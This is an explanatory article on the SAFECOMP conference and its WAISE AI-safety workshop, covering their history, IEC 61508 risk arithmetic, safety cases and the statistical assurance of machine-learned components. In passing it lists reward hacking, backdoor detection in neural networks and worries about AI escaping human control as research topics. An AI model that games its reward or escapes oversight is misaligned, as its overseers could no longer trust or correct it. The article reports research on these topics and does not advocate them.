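# SAFECOMP and its WAISE workshop on AI safety engineering

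## What are SAFECOMP and WAISE, and who runs them?

SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is a yearly meeting about computer systems that can hurt people when they fail, such as railway signalling, medical devices, aircraft controls and the protection systems of nuclear plants. A European committee of industrial safety engineers founded it in 1979 and still supports it. WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, is a one-day event about making systems that contain AI safe enough for critical uses. It has run alongside SAFECOMP every year since 2018. The 45th SAFECOMP took place in Valencia on 22–25 September 2026, with the ninth WAISE on the first day.

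### What safety engineers mean by "safe"

The field uses several ordinary words in narrow senses. A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. A level crossing whose barriers stay up while a train approaches is in a hazardous state even if the road is empty. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the electronics that detect the train and lower the barriers. Replacing the crossing with a bridge would also make the road safer, but that is not functional safety. *Assurance* means both justified confidence that a system has a required property and the work of producing that confidence.

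Safety is distinct from the other two properties in the conference's name, reliability and security. Reliability is how consistently a system delivers its service, and security is how well it withstands deliberate attack. A system can be safe without being reliable. For example, a train that never moves is safe but doesn't transport anyone.

That is also why engineers do not simply maximise safety. Tom Anderson, a computer scientist at Newcastle, made this point in an invited paper in *SAFECOMP '93*, the conference proceedings edited by Górski (1993). He argued that if safety were really paramount, the right choice would almost always be not to build the system, or at least to leave it switched off. He also thought it pointless to ask whether a system is absolutely safe. Better questions were how safe it should be, how unsafe it could be and still be adequate, and how safe it had proved in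 operation. He wanted safety quantified as far as possible, regarded an inability to do so as a deficiency, and saw rankings or comparisons as a weaker substitute.

Anderson offered no single definition of "safe". The usual starting point is that the system will not kill anyone, but that leaves open whether a safe system may cause injuries, pollution or ruinous financial losses. He cared much more that the engineers on a project decide such questions than what they decide.

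### From Stuttgart to Valencia

The first SAFECOMP meeting was a workshop of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), held in Stuttgart on 16–18 May 1979. Rudolf Lauber, one of the founders, edited its proceedings, *Safety of computer control systems* (Lauber, 1980). Another founder, Sandro Bologna, named Lauber, Wolfgang Ehrenberger, Robert Taylor and "many others" as founders in *CFP*, a message to a system-safety mailing list (Bologna, 2016). He recalled that the original aim was to get industry and academia together to discuss real problems.

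SAFECOMP began in 1979 but skipped 1980, 1981 and 1984, although later organisers describe it as an annual event dating from 1979. A summary of a 1987 symposium volume from the Safety and Reliability Society, a British professional body, lists the conference years up to then as 1979, 1982, 1983, 1985 and 1986. The 1993 conference was the 12th, whereas an unbroken annual series would have reached its 15th. That count is consistent with three missed years and one conference a year from 1987.

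The 1987 meeting was probably that same symposium. The catalogue entry for the Safety and Reliability Society's *Achieving safety and reliability with computer systems* (1987) gives the location as Altrincham, Manchester, and lists SAFECOMP's parent organisation among the co-sponsors. SAFECOMP's *General Information* (1997) also lists Manchester as a past host city. From 1993 onwards, the conference number rises by one each year.

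The conference moves every year. According to SAFECOMP's *About the Conference*, by 1998 it had been held in Germany, Britain, Italy, France, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Poland, and twice in the United States (West Lafayette and Anaheim). It has since stayed in Europe. dblp's *International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security (SAFECOMP)*, part of a bibliographic database for computer science, lists cities such as Budapest, Edinburgh, Gdansk, Naples and York, with Toulouse appearing three times. The 2020 edition was planned for Lisbon, but the organisers moved the conference and its workshops online because of COVID-19, as Schoitsch (2020) noted in the preface to that year's workshop papers.

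### The committee behind the conference

The founding body, the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS), is a standing organisation despite its name. Its Technical Committee 7 (EWICS TC7) deals with reliability, safety and security. CIPedia's *EWICS* gives its mission as promoting the "economical and efficient realisation of programmable industrial systems" through education, exchange of information, and standards and guidelines. The committee wrote guidelines, which Redmill and Bishop (1988) edited as *Dependability of critical computer systems*.

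SAFECOMP's chairs have come from both industry and universities. Gerd Rabe of TÜV Nord, a German technical inspection company, chaired it in 1999, and Francesca Saglietti of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg did in 2020. People tend to stay involved with the conference for a long time. For example, Erwin Schoitsch, an Austrian researcher, sat on the programme committee in 1993, edited the proceedings in 1996 and 2010, and was a contact for workshop proposals in 2026.

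EWICS TC7 leaves the running of each edition to a university or research institute, which hosts the event and provides its chairs. The planning timeline in *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), a set of slides from KTH, the Stockholm university that hosted that year, gives an idea of what EWICS TC7 handles. The agenda for a meeting on 16 September 2024, the day before the Florence edition, covered Stockholm's programme committee, organising committee, sponsors and draft call for papers. The programme committee met the following April, and EWICS met again in Stockholm for a whole day before the workshops opened. So EWICS TC7 has a say in who runs the conference and what the call invites, while a separate programme committee selects the papers.

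### Format, size and mix

SAFECOMP opens with a day of parallel workshops. A three-day conference follows in a single track, so everyone can attend every session. Springer publishes the papers in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series, normally with one volume for the conference and another for the workshops.

KTH counted 198 people at the Stockholm edition, including the workshops, and 140 at the main conference. Half were from academia and half from industry, and about 60% came from outside Sweden. The main conference has hardly grown in three decades. In 1997 the organisers said it usually drew up to 150 people. The number of workshops has grown, from four in 2024 to a record eight in 2025. SafeComp, as the organisers now spell the name, had eight again in 2026.

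| Workshop | Edition in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CSRIS | 1st | Cybersecure supply chains for industrial systems |
| SASSUR | 13th | New approaches to assurance for critical systems |
| DECSoS | 21st | Dependable embedded and cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) |
| ORCAS | 1st | Overreliance on cognitive AI systems in safety-critical domains |
| SafetyNXT | 2nd | Disruptive safety challenges and paradigms |
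| DAIES | 1st | Dependable AI in embedded systems |
| SENSEI | 5th | Interactions between safety and security |
| WAISE | 9th | AI safety engineering |

Each workshop has its own organisers, who apply to the conference with a two- or three-page proposal covering scope, format, reviewing, committee and any previous editions. At least three reviewers read each full paper. The workshops are moderately selective. According to the publisher's description of the 2025 workshop volume, reproduced on AbeBooks, six of the workshops accepted 43 of 61 submissions, about 70%.

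People involved in SAFECOMP disagree about whether it still does what its founders wanted. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld who had taken part in the programme committee's debates, described a row there in 2008 over why so few papers came from companies. Alberto Pasquini, who had chaired the programme committee in 1999, suggested that people in industry saw SAFECOMP as an academic conference with little relevance to them, which infuriated the academics on the committee. Ladkin checked past paper lists and found that most papers did come from universities and similar research laboratories. He thought reviewing was part of the problem, because company authors have to protect intellectual property and satisfy lawyers, so their papers look thin by academic standards. Eight years later he judged that the conference had adjusted somewhat but was "still heavily academic". Bologna agreed, and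 added that academics advance their careers more through citations than by solving industry's problems.

The even split among attendees in Stockholm does not really answer Ladkin's complaint, which was about who writes and selects the papers. The 2026 timetable in SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* does show some room for other kinds of contribution. Besides 23 full papers, it lists 30 position papers, presented ten to a half-hour slot with posters afterwards, and a session on industrial safety engineering.

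AI has also spread beyond WAISE into the main conference. The same programme had a main-conference session on the safety of AI-based systems, papers in other sessions on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and the risk of machine-learned classifiers, and a keynote on the safety of "physical AI" by a speaker from Amazon Robotics. In 1993 the sessions covered topics such as formal methods, testing, programming languages and security.

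### How WAISE began

The call for papers for the first WAISE circulated in April 2018, and Faria (2018) forwarded it to a system-safety mailing list under the title *WAISE 2018*. The workshop, held on 18 September in Västerås, Sweden, had four organisers: Huascar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute; Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos; Rob Alexander of the University of York; and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath.

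Their steering committee was unusually mixed for a safety engineering event. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville were AI researchers known for warning that advanced AI might escape human control. Mark Nitzberg came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon was a safety engineer who worked on self-driving cars. The other members were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at the Sorbonne, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French computing institute INRIA.

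The mixture was deliberate. The organisers wrote that work on AI safety ranged from pure moral philosophy to pure engineering, and that building safe machines would take both. They were especially worried that systems were acting with less human control while relying more on models fitted to data, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. That combination is a particular problem in cars, care robots and factory robots that work beside people.

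### What the workshop has asked for

The 2018 call invited papers on 29 topics. Many were standard safety engineering topics applied to AI, such as risk assessment, certification and runtime monitoring. Others came from the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. These included *value alignment* (whether a system's goals match human values), *reward hacking* (earning a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend) and *scalable oversight* (supervising a system whose work people cannot check in full). The call also listed unwanted side effects and *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

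WAISE's *Call for Contributions* for 2022 and its 2024 successor of the same title show which of these lasted.

| Topic | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and goal alignment | Yes | No | No |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, for reinforcement learning |
| Negative side effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI and large language models | No | No | Yes |

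By 2022 the organisers had also dropped the trolley problem, the weaponisation of AI, and "loss of values", and had added teamwork between people and autonomous systems. In 2024 they added formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design. The lists shift from the goals an AI system might have towards what an engineer can specify and test, though unevenly, since scalable oversight returned and ethically aligned design was listed throughout. The lists were also open to other subjects, so a paper's topic did not have to appear on them.

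The 2024 call for papers included work on using language models "in engineering safety-critical systems", which treats them mainly as tools for engineers. It did not list making the models themselves safe as a separate topic.

The organisers also changed. Of the original four, only Avila-García remained in 2022, joined by Simos Gerasimou of York, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin, Chih-Hong Cheng (then at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS) and Zakaria Chihani of CEA LIST. The same five organised the 2024 workshop. York and CEA LIST thus had members among the organisers at both ends of that period. Neither later call lists a steering committee, so it is unclear how long Russell and Yampolskiy remained involved.

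### The sister workshops

Some of the same people also brought the subject to AI researchers through two workshops, SafeAI at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists Espinoza first among the editors, and he appears again in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*. Theodorou and Castillo-Effen were among the organisers of the 2023 SafeAI, which Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) summarised in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*. Espinoza, Theodorou and Castillo-Effen are all listed for that year's AISafety in dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*.

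WAISE's audience is people who build and certify trains, cars and medical devices, whereas the sister workshops met among people who develop AI methods. The 2019 SafeAI workshop in Honolulu had 22 papers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. An IBM team won the best-paper award for a way of detecting backdoors in neural networks, and one session was on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Koopman also had a paper there, on how many operating conditions, objects and events a self-driving car has to handle.

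Organisations concerned with catastrophic risk were also more visibly involved in SafeAI and AISafety than in WAISE. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER helped to organise both workshops. SafeAI seems to have last met in 2023 and AISafety in 2024.

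## How did SAFECOMP's engineers argue that conventional software was safe?

Engineers first asked what could hurt someone and how often people would tolerate it. From that they calculated how reliably the protective equipment had to work, built it to that level, and recorded their reasons for believing that it met that level. IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s, turned this sequence into a set procedure for electrical and programmable systems.

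### From a hazard to a number

Suppose the reaction gives off heat, so that if the cooling fails, pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. An ordinary control system normally keeps the pressure down. If it fails to, a separate shutdown system uses its own pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve to cut off the feed.

Engineers look for hazards before they design anything in detail, and they look only for dangerous failures. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, contrasts a car engine that cuts out on starting, which is a nuisance, with a wheel that falls off at speed, which is a danger. Similarly, a needless shutdown of the reactor wastes a batch, while a missed shutdown may kill people. The hazard here is dangerous pressure, which the engineers expect about once in ten years.

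Next they set a tolerable risk, say one burst vessel in 20,000 years. IEC 61508 ties this choice to "the current values of society" and defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin criticized these definitions. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people kept driving, so by the standard's logic the roads were safe. The standard also does not specify who must accept the risk.

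The requirement then follows from simple arithmetic. If every missed shutdown leads to a burst, which is a pessimistic assumption, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous pressure × probability that the shutdown fails

If the left side is 1/20,000 and the first factor on the right is 1/10, the shutdown may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The *IEC 61508 FAQ* from Green Hills Software, which supplies software for such systems, describes these levels.

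| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The reactor needs a 2,000-fold reduction, so its shutdown function falls in SIL 3. These bands apply to functions that have to act once a year or less. For functions that have to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

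The standard sets out the work as a sequence of 16 stages, with a single hazard analysis at the third, followed by design, installation, checking, operation and disposal. Ladkin objected that design always brings new hazards. For example, if someone decides to connect the sensor to the computer with a cable, the cable can break. Under the standard, further analyses "may be necessary", but Ladkin considered them inevitable and complained that developers got no guidance on where to fit them in.

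### Showing that the system meets the number

For hardware, engineers can largely calculate the answer. A stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. If such hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and technicians test the valve every T years, it will be out of action about λT/2 of the time. With yearly tests, the reactor's target allows the valve, sensor and computer together one hidden failure in 1,000 years. Testing twice a year would allow two.

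Software fails because somebody made a mistake, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances return. Engineers call these *systematic* failures, as opposed to the random failures of parts that wear out. Systematic failures are common. *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), in the ILO Encyclopaedia, cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 60% of the failures, the cause existed before the system went into use.

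Engineers can estimate a program's failure rate by testing it, but this takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the shutdown program fails on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands, they would have to run about 6,000 realistic tests without a failure, and start again after any change to the program. Waiting for that many real demands would take 60,000 years. The ILO Encyclopaedia calls such quantification difficult and often impossible for complex systems, so the field came to rely on prescribed methods. A higher SIL requires stricter methods of specification, coding and review. This reasoning is weak because nobody has shown that a given set of methods yields a given failure rate. In a lecture called *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) asked whether the standards rest on sound computer science.

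With formal methods, engineers write the specification in mathematical notation and prove that the design or code satisfies it. This gives stronger evidence than testing because a proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only one. In the SAFECOMP '93 volume, edited by Górski, a paper by N. J. Ward discusses the software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Ward's team analysed the program mathematically after other engineers had written it.

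A proof cannot show that the specification is right. If the specification requires the system to act at 12 bar and the vessel fails at 11, the proof still succeeds. Part 7 of IEC 61508, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued in 2009 under the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, therefore suggests animating a formal specification, so that people can watch the behaviour it describes and notice when it is not what they wanted.

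Engineers who use design diversity instead assume that some mistakes will survive. Two teams each build a shutdown channel in a different way, and either channel can stop the reactor. If each channel fails on 1 in 50 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together on 4 in 10,000 demands, just inside the target. But if a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as an error in the specification both teams used, those failures alone occur on 20 in 10,000 demands, four times the target.

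The argument therefore depends on how different the two channels are. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, a SAFECOMP 1999 paper, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky argued that managers had little more than intuition to go on when deciding which ways of making the versions differ were worth paying for. They also asked how to test the common belief that teams who work differently make different mistakes.

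### Did the EWICS guidelines shape the standard?

In the 1980s, companies were moving safety functions from hard-wired circuits to computers, often with poor specifications and documentation. EWICS TC7, a committee the European Commission had sponsored since 1978, wrote its guidelines in response. An early collection came out in Cologne in 1985, and the three volumes of *Dependability of critical computer systems* followed between 1988 and 1990. The first volume contained six guidelines, on documentation, requirements, software development, hardware, checking, and techniques for checking.

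Michel Carpentier, a director general at the Commission, wrote in a foreword reproduced by AbeBooks that the guidelines had already "influenced the work of international standardisation bodies". The Commission had paid for the guidelines, and Carpentier gave no examples of this influence.

Part 7 of the standard, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, refers readers to the first volume for project management, the second for checklists, the third for formal methods, and the 1985 collection for documentation. It also cites SAFECOMP papers from 1983, 1988 and 1992, including one on the safety of a driverless metro. But these references are in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements.

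EWICS appears less in accounts of where the standard's main ideas came from. The ILO Encyclopaedia article, written while IEC 61508 was still a draft, credits early guidance to the Health and Safety Executive, a German draft standard and two American engineering bodies. The abstract of Ron Bell's history, *Safety critical systems* (2017), does not mention EWICS, but this does not settle the matter because it describes the paper as a personal account and not an authoritative one. Carpentier's claim holds for the standard's catalogue of techniques, but there is no comparable evidence for the SILs or the risk calculation.

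### Writing the argument down

By this stage the reactor's engineers have a hazard list, calculations, proofs and test reports, but someone still has to explain why these together show that the plant is safe. That explanation is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a marked shift in Europe from only requiring companies to comply with detailed rules to requiring them to make this argument themselves.

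Long safety cases in ordinary prose are hard to follow, so researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a diagram. The reactor's case might contain these elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The shutdown system keeps the risk of a burst vessel tolerable |
| Context | Rounded box | The hazard list, the operating limits, the tolerable rate of one burst in 20,000 years |
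| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | The shutdown fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Dangerous pressure arises no more than once in ten years |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Failure calculations, valve test records, timing analysis, software tests |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link claims to their context and assumptions. A second branch usually argues that the developers used methods strict enough for the SIL.

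The diagram is most useful when something changes. Suppose the plant adopts a new recipe and dangerous pressure now arises every two years. The expected accident rate rises to one in 4,000 years even though the shutdown system is unchanged, and the system would have to be five times as reliable to restore the original rate. A reader can follow the arrows from the assumption to see which claims have failed.

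At SAFECOMP 1999, Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* set out a method for keeping a safety case up to date. Its main example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system that must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They mark the tool's timing results as unreliable and trace the effect up through the argument, first to the 2.7-second claim and then to the 5-second requirement. The requirement still has support, because the tests did not depend on the faulty tool and showed responses well within the limit. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, but Kelly and McDermid thought it better to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the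 2.7-second claim, and nothing above it would have to change.

They concluded that a good safety case should have slack in it, and compared a safety margin to a car's crumple zone. They also admitted that GSN does not record every dependency. One piece of evidence often feeds into another, and the diagram may not show that. The method marks everything that a change might affect, and an engineer must then decide what it does affect. More than twenty years later, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found in their review *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021) that companies still did this work by hand, with frequent errors and at high cost, and that the published methods still flagged too much.

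### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who are asked to argue that their system is safe will look for reasons why it is. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had treated the job as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A careful search would have found the danger. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people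 who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases".

The research community's main answer is a method that requires engineers to address *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. For the reactor, one defeater might be that the control and shutdown systems read pressure through the same pipe. If the pipe blocks, the control system lets the pressure climb and the shutdown system doesn't detect the rise. The engineers then have to show that this cannot happen, change the design, or state that they accept the remaining doubt.

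Robin Bloomfield, who sat on SAFECOMP's programme committee in 1993, and the computer scientist John Rushby built an approach called Assurance 2.0 around this idea. They want each step of the argument to be as close to logical deduction as possible, and each piece of evidence to favour the claim over its opposite. A case is finished when its writers know of no unanswered doubt that could change the decision. This only partly answers Leveson's objection, because the people looking for defeaters may be the people who want approval, and they can list only the doubts they think of.

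Two papers at the 2026 conference addressed remaining problems. According to SafeComp's programme, Rohlinger, Ratiu and colleagues presented work on finding defeaters in accident and incident reports. These reports don't depend on the imagination or goodwill of a system's own developers, but they favour failures that have already happened. Bloomfield and Rushby presented a paper on probabilistic confidence in Assurance 2.0 arguments. Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If a case rests on ten independent claims and the engineers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 60% sure that all ten hold.

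### When someone wants the system to fail

The reactor calculation multiplied two rates, which is valid only if dangerous pressure and a failed shutdown are independent. An attacker can cause both together by disabling the shutdown system and then the cooling. Thirty years without an incident are also little evidence against an attack by someone who learned of a flaw yesterday. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which do the same job as the reactor's shutdown computer.

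Security engineers want to close security holes within days. Under IEC 61508, however, engineers must return to an earlier stage of the process after a modification, because even a patch that adds encryption might slow the program enough to break the timing claim. The plant must therefore either run software with a known hole while the engineers redo their checks, or run patched software that nobody has fully checked. Separating the parts that face the network from the safety function eases the problem, because engineers can then patch those parts quickly without redoing the whole safety case.

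Safety and security goals sometimes conflict. A security team may want a password on every control, while the safety team wants anyone in the room to be able to stop the reactor at once. In a joint analysis, both teams work from the same description of the plant. They check whether each security measure could cause or prolong a hazard, and how an attacker could abuse each safety measure. They might leave the stop button free but require a password to restart the reactor, change the pressure limit or switch off the protection. An intruder could then ruin a batch but could not disable the shutdown from the control panel. This works because a reactor, unlike an aircraft in flight, is safe once stopped.

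The SENSEI and DECSoS workshops regularly host this work, and SENSEI invites papers on joint risk assessment and testing. The main SafeComp conference also listed a 2026 position paper by White, Paige and Wassyng on safety and security analyses that benefit each other.

Security engineers have also borrowed the safety case. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) studied "security assurance cases", which argue that a product is acceptably secure. The car security standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires them. Mohamad found that companies mostly left individual teams to handle the evidence, without a company-wide system, and that the obstacles were more organisational than technical.

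## How can a machine-learned component be shown to be safe enough?

Engineers usually cannot prove that a *machine-learned component*, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than programmed, does what it should. Instead, they collect partial evidence: the data cover the conditions of use, failures are rare in tests, a few properties hold mathematically, and another mechanism will intervene when the component fails.

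### What machine learning takes away

Some cars brake automatically when their camera system detects a pedestrian. The engineers of the reactor shutdown could write down what they wanted, such as closing the valve above 12 bar, and check the program against it. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising pedestrians from millions of pixel values that works for a wheelchair user, a child half hidden by a parked car and someone carrying a mattress. Developers instead collect labelled pictures and fit a neural network to them. A reviewer can read all of the network's numbers without learning which people it will miss, and training it on different pictures changes those numbers.

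This undermines the prescribed methods engineers relied on for conventional software. Those methods find mistakes in written code, but many of the mistakes in learned components are in the data. Aviation also relies on such methods, and its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). Pai nonetheless expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components.

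### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians each stay in view for 100 video frames, and the detector finds them in 99% of frames. It might miss every person for a single frame, which hardly matters, or it might miss ten people in all 100 frames, and the car could hit them. The detection rate is the same in both cases. That rate also counts a miss at 80 metres the same as a miss at 8 metres, and it ignores the different harm from a false alarm, which can make a car brake hard in front of a lorry.

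Long runs of misses are likely because a trained network always responds the same way to the same input, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Pai works through the consequences for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight, and the component bases its decision on 12 images. Suppose it raises the alert when it finds the sign in at least six. If misses were independent, a network that missed 12% of images would miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If each miss lasted for the whole sequence, the same network would miss 1,200 in 10,000.

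### Arguing from the data

Early WAISE papers concentrated on data, which had become the nearest thing to a specification. In "Boxing Clever", from the first workshop in 2018, Ashmore and Hill proposed dividing the input space into boxes and counting the training examples in each. A nearly empty box shows where the network has had little training data and suggests what to test. Repeating the count on inputs received in operation can reveal distribution shift.

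In 2019 Burton and colleagues used pedestrian recognition to examine how much a performance result should add to confidence in a safety case. A good score means little if the test pictures differ from the road or are badly labelled. In 2020 Gauerhof and colleagues derived requirements for a pedestrian detector and its data from what the car has to do at a crossing. Such arguments expose the assumptions behind an accuracy figure. But they share the weakness of the older prescribed methods, because meeting the data requirements does not establish a failure rate.

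### Covering the operating conditions

Later work tried to define "enough data" in terms engineers could count. It started from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system should work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to aircraft in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, using the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly as their example.

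The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Engineers merge related parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the range of each remaining parameter into intervals called bins. They then check whether the tests include at least one data point in every remaining combination of bins. If coverage is below 100%, the missing combinations give them a list of new scenarios to run.

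Their test case was VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Together these gave 55,296,000 combinations. The team cut this to 192,000 by treating the other aircraft as flying level and leaving out the previous advice. They then removed combinations that could not physically lead to a conflict. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most about 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left and a danger zone of 100 feet, aircraft more than 633 feet apart in height cannot come into conflict. The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

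Their existing database had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%. They had expected a low figure because nobody had designed the scenarios for coverage. The result is still a useful warning against judging test data by volume.

Stefani and colleagues say that the final reduction, of about 60%, preserves every safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful for aircraft moving apart. Such an encounter is harmless only if the system does not tell a pilot to descend while climbing away, and a test should catch that kind of error. Because of the much larger first reduction, the figures also don't cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

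A pedestrian detector would be far harder to cover. Ten parameters with ten bins each make ten billion combinations, and the method does not handle categories with no natural scale, such as types of clothing. According to the paper, covering a bin also does not show that it is safe. One test shows only that those conditions were tried. The network may have given the wrong answer, or may give one for a slightly different input in the same bin.

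EASA also asks for representative data, meaning that conditions appear in realistic proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that the literature still lacks a full process for making data both representative and complete. The two aims conflict because filling every bin equally puts far more rare situations into the test set than a driver would meet. This helps engineers find faults, but they can no longer use the raw failure count to estimate the failure rate on the road.

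### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a detector fails in each case with probability p, and the cases are independent and typical of real use. It then passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need enough tests that a detector exactly at that limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

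If there is one failure, the total rises to about 47,400.

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if each pedestrian stays in view for three seconds, those frames contain only about 333 people. If the detector either finds or misses each person for the whole three seconds, a perfect run supports a failure rate of no better than about 1 in 110. Weaker dependence between frames also reduces the effective sample size. A rough rule from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 90 frames per person and a correlation of only 0.1, 29,956 frames are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones.

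The result can also expire. Pai defines a model's failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ [1 if the response to x is wrong, otherwise 0] × P(x occurs)

Distribution shift changes how often each input occurs. If engineers tested only by day, but a tenth of encounters happen at night and the detector fails in 1 in 100 of those, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 900, even though the daytime result still holds. Retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong. A new network may fix old errors but miss people the old one detected, so the count strictly starts again, as it does for conventional software. Developers who reuse the old test set and keep choosing whichever network passes it gradually fit their network to the test.

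Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new successes needed. In a Bayesian calculation, engineers begin with a belief about the failure rate and update it with every result. If they count their earlier evidence as 20,000 independent successes, they need only about 10,000 more. If that evidence comes from an older version of the network and they count each success as a tenth of one, they need about 28,000 more. The reduction therefore depends on their judgement of how similar the two versions are.

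Burton, Herd and Zacchi addressed the uncertainty in such estimates in 2024. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp questioned the use of a single failure rate, because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than on a clear day. They divided the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and kept a separate estimate for each. If the car calculates a 70% probability that it is raining, 70% of the new evidence goes to the rain estimates.

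They also record how much evidence supports each estimate. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it falls from 0.1 after 18 observations to 0.001 after 1,998. Engineers can then distinguish situations where the detector does well from those where it has hardly been tested. In a trial with an object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, the method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that were not visible in a single rate.

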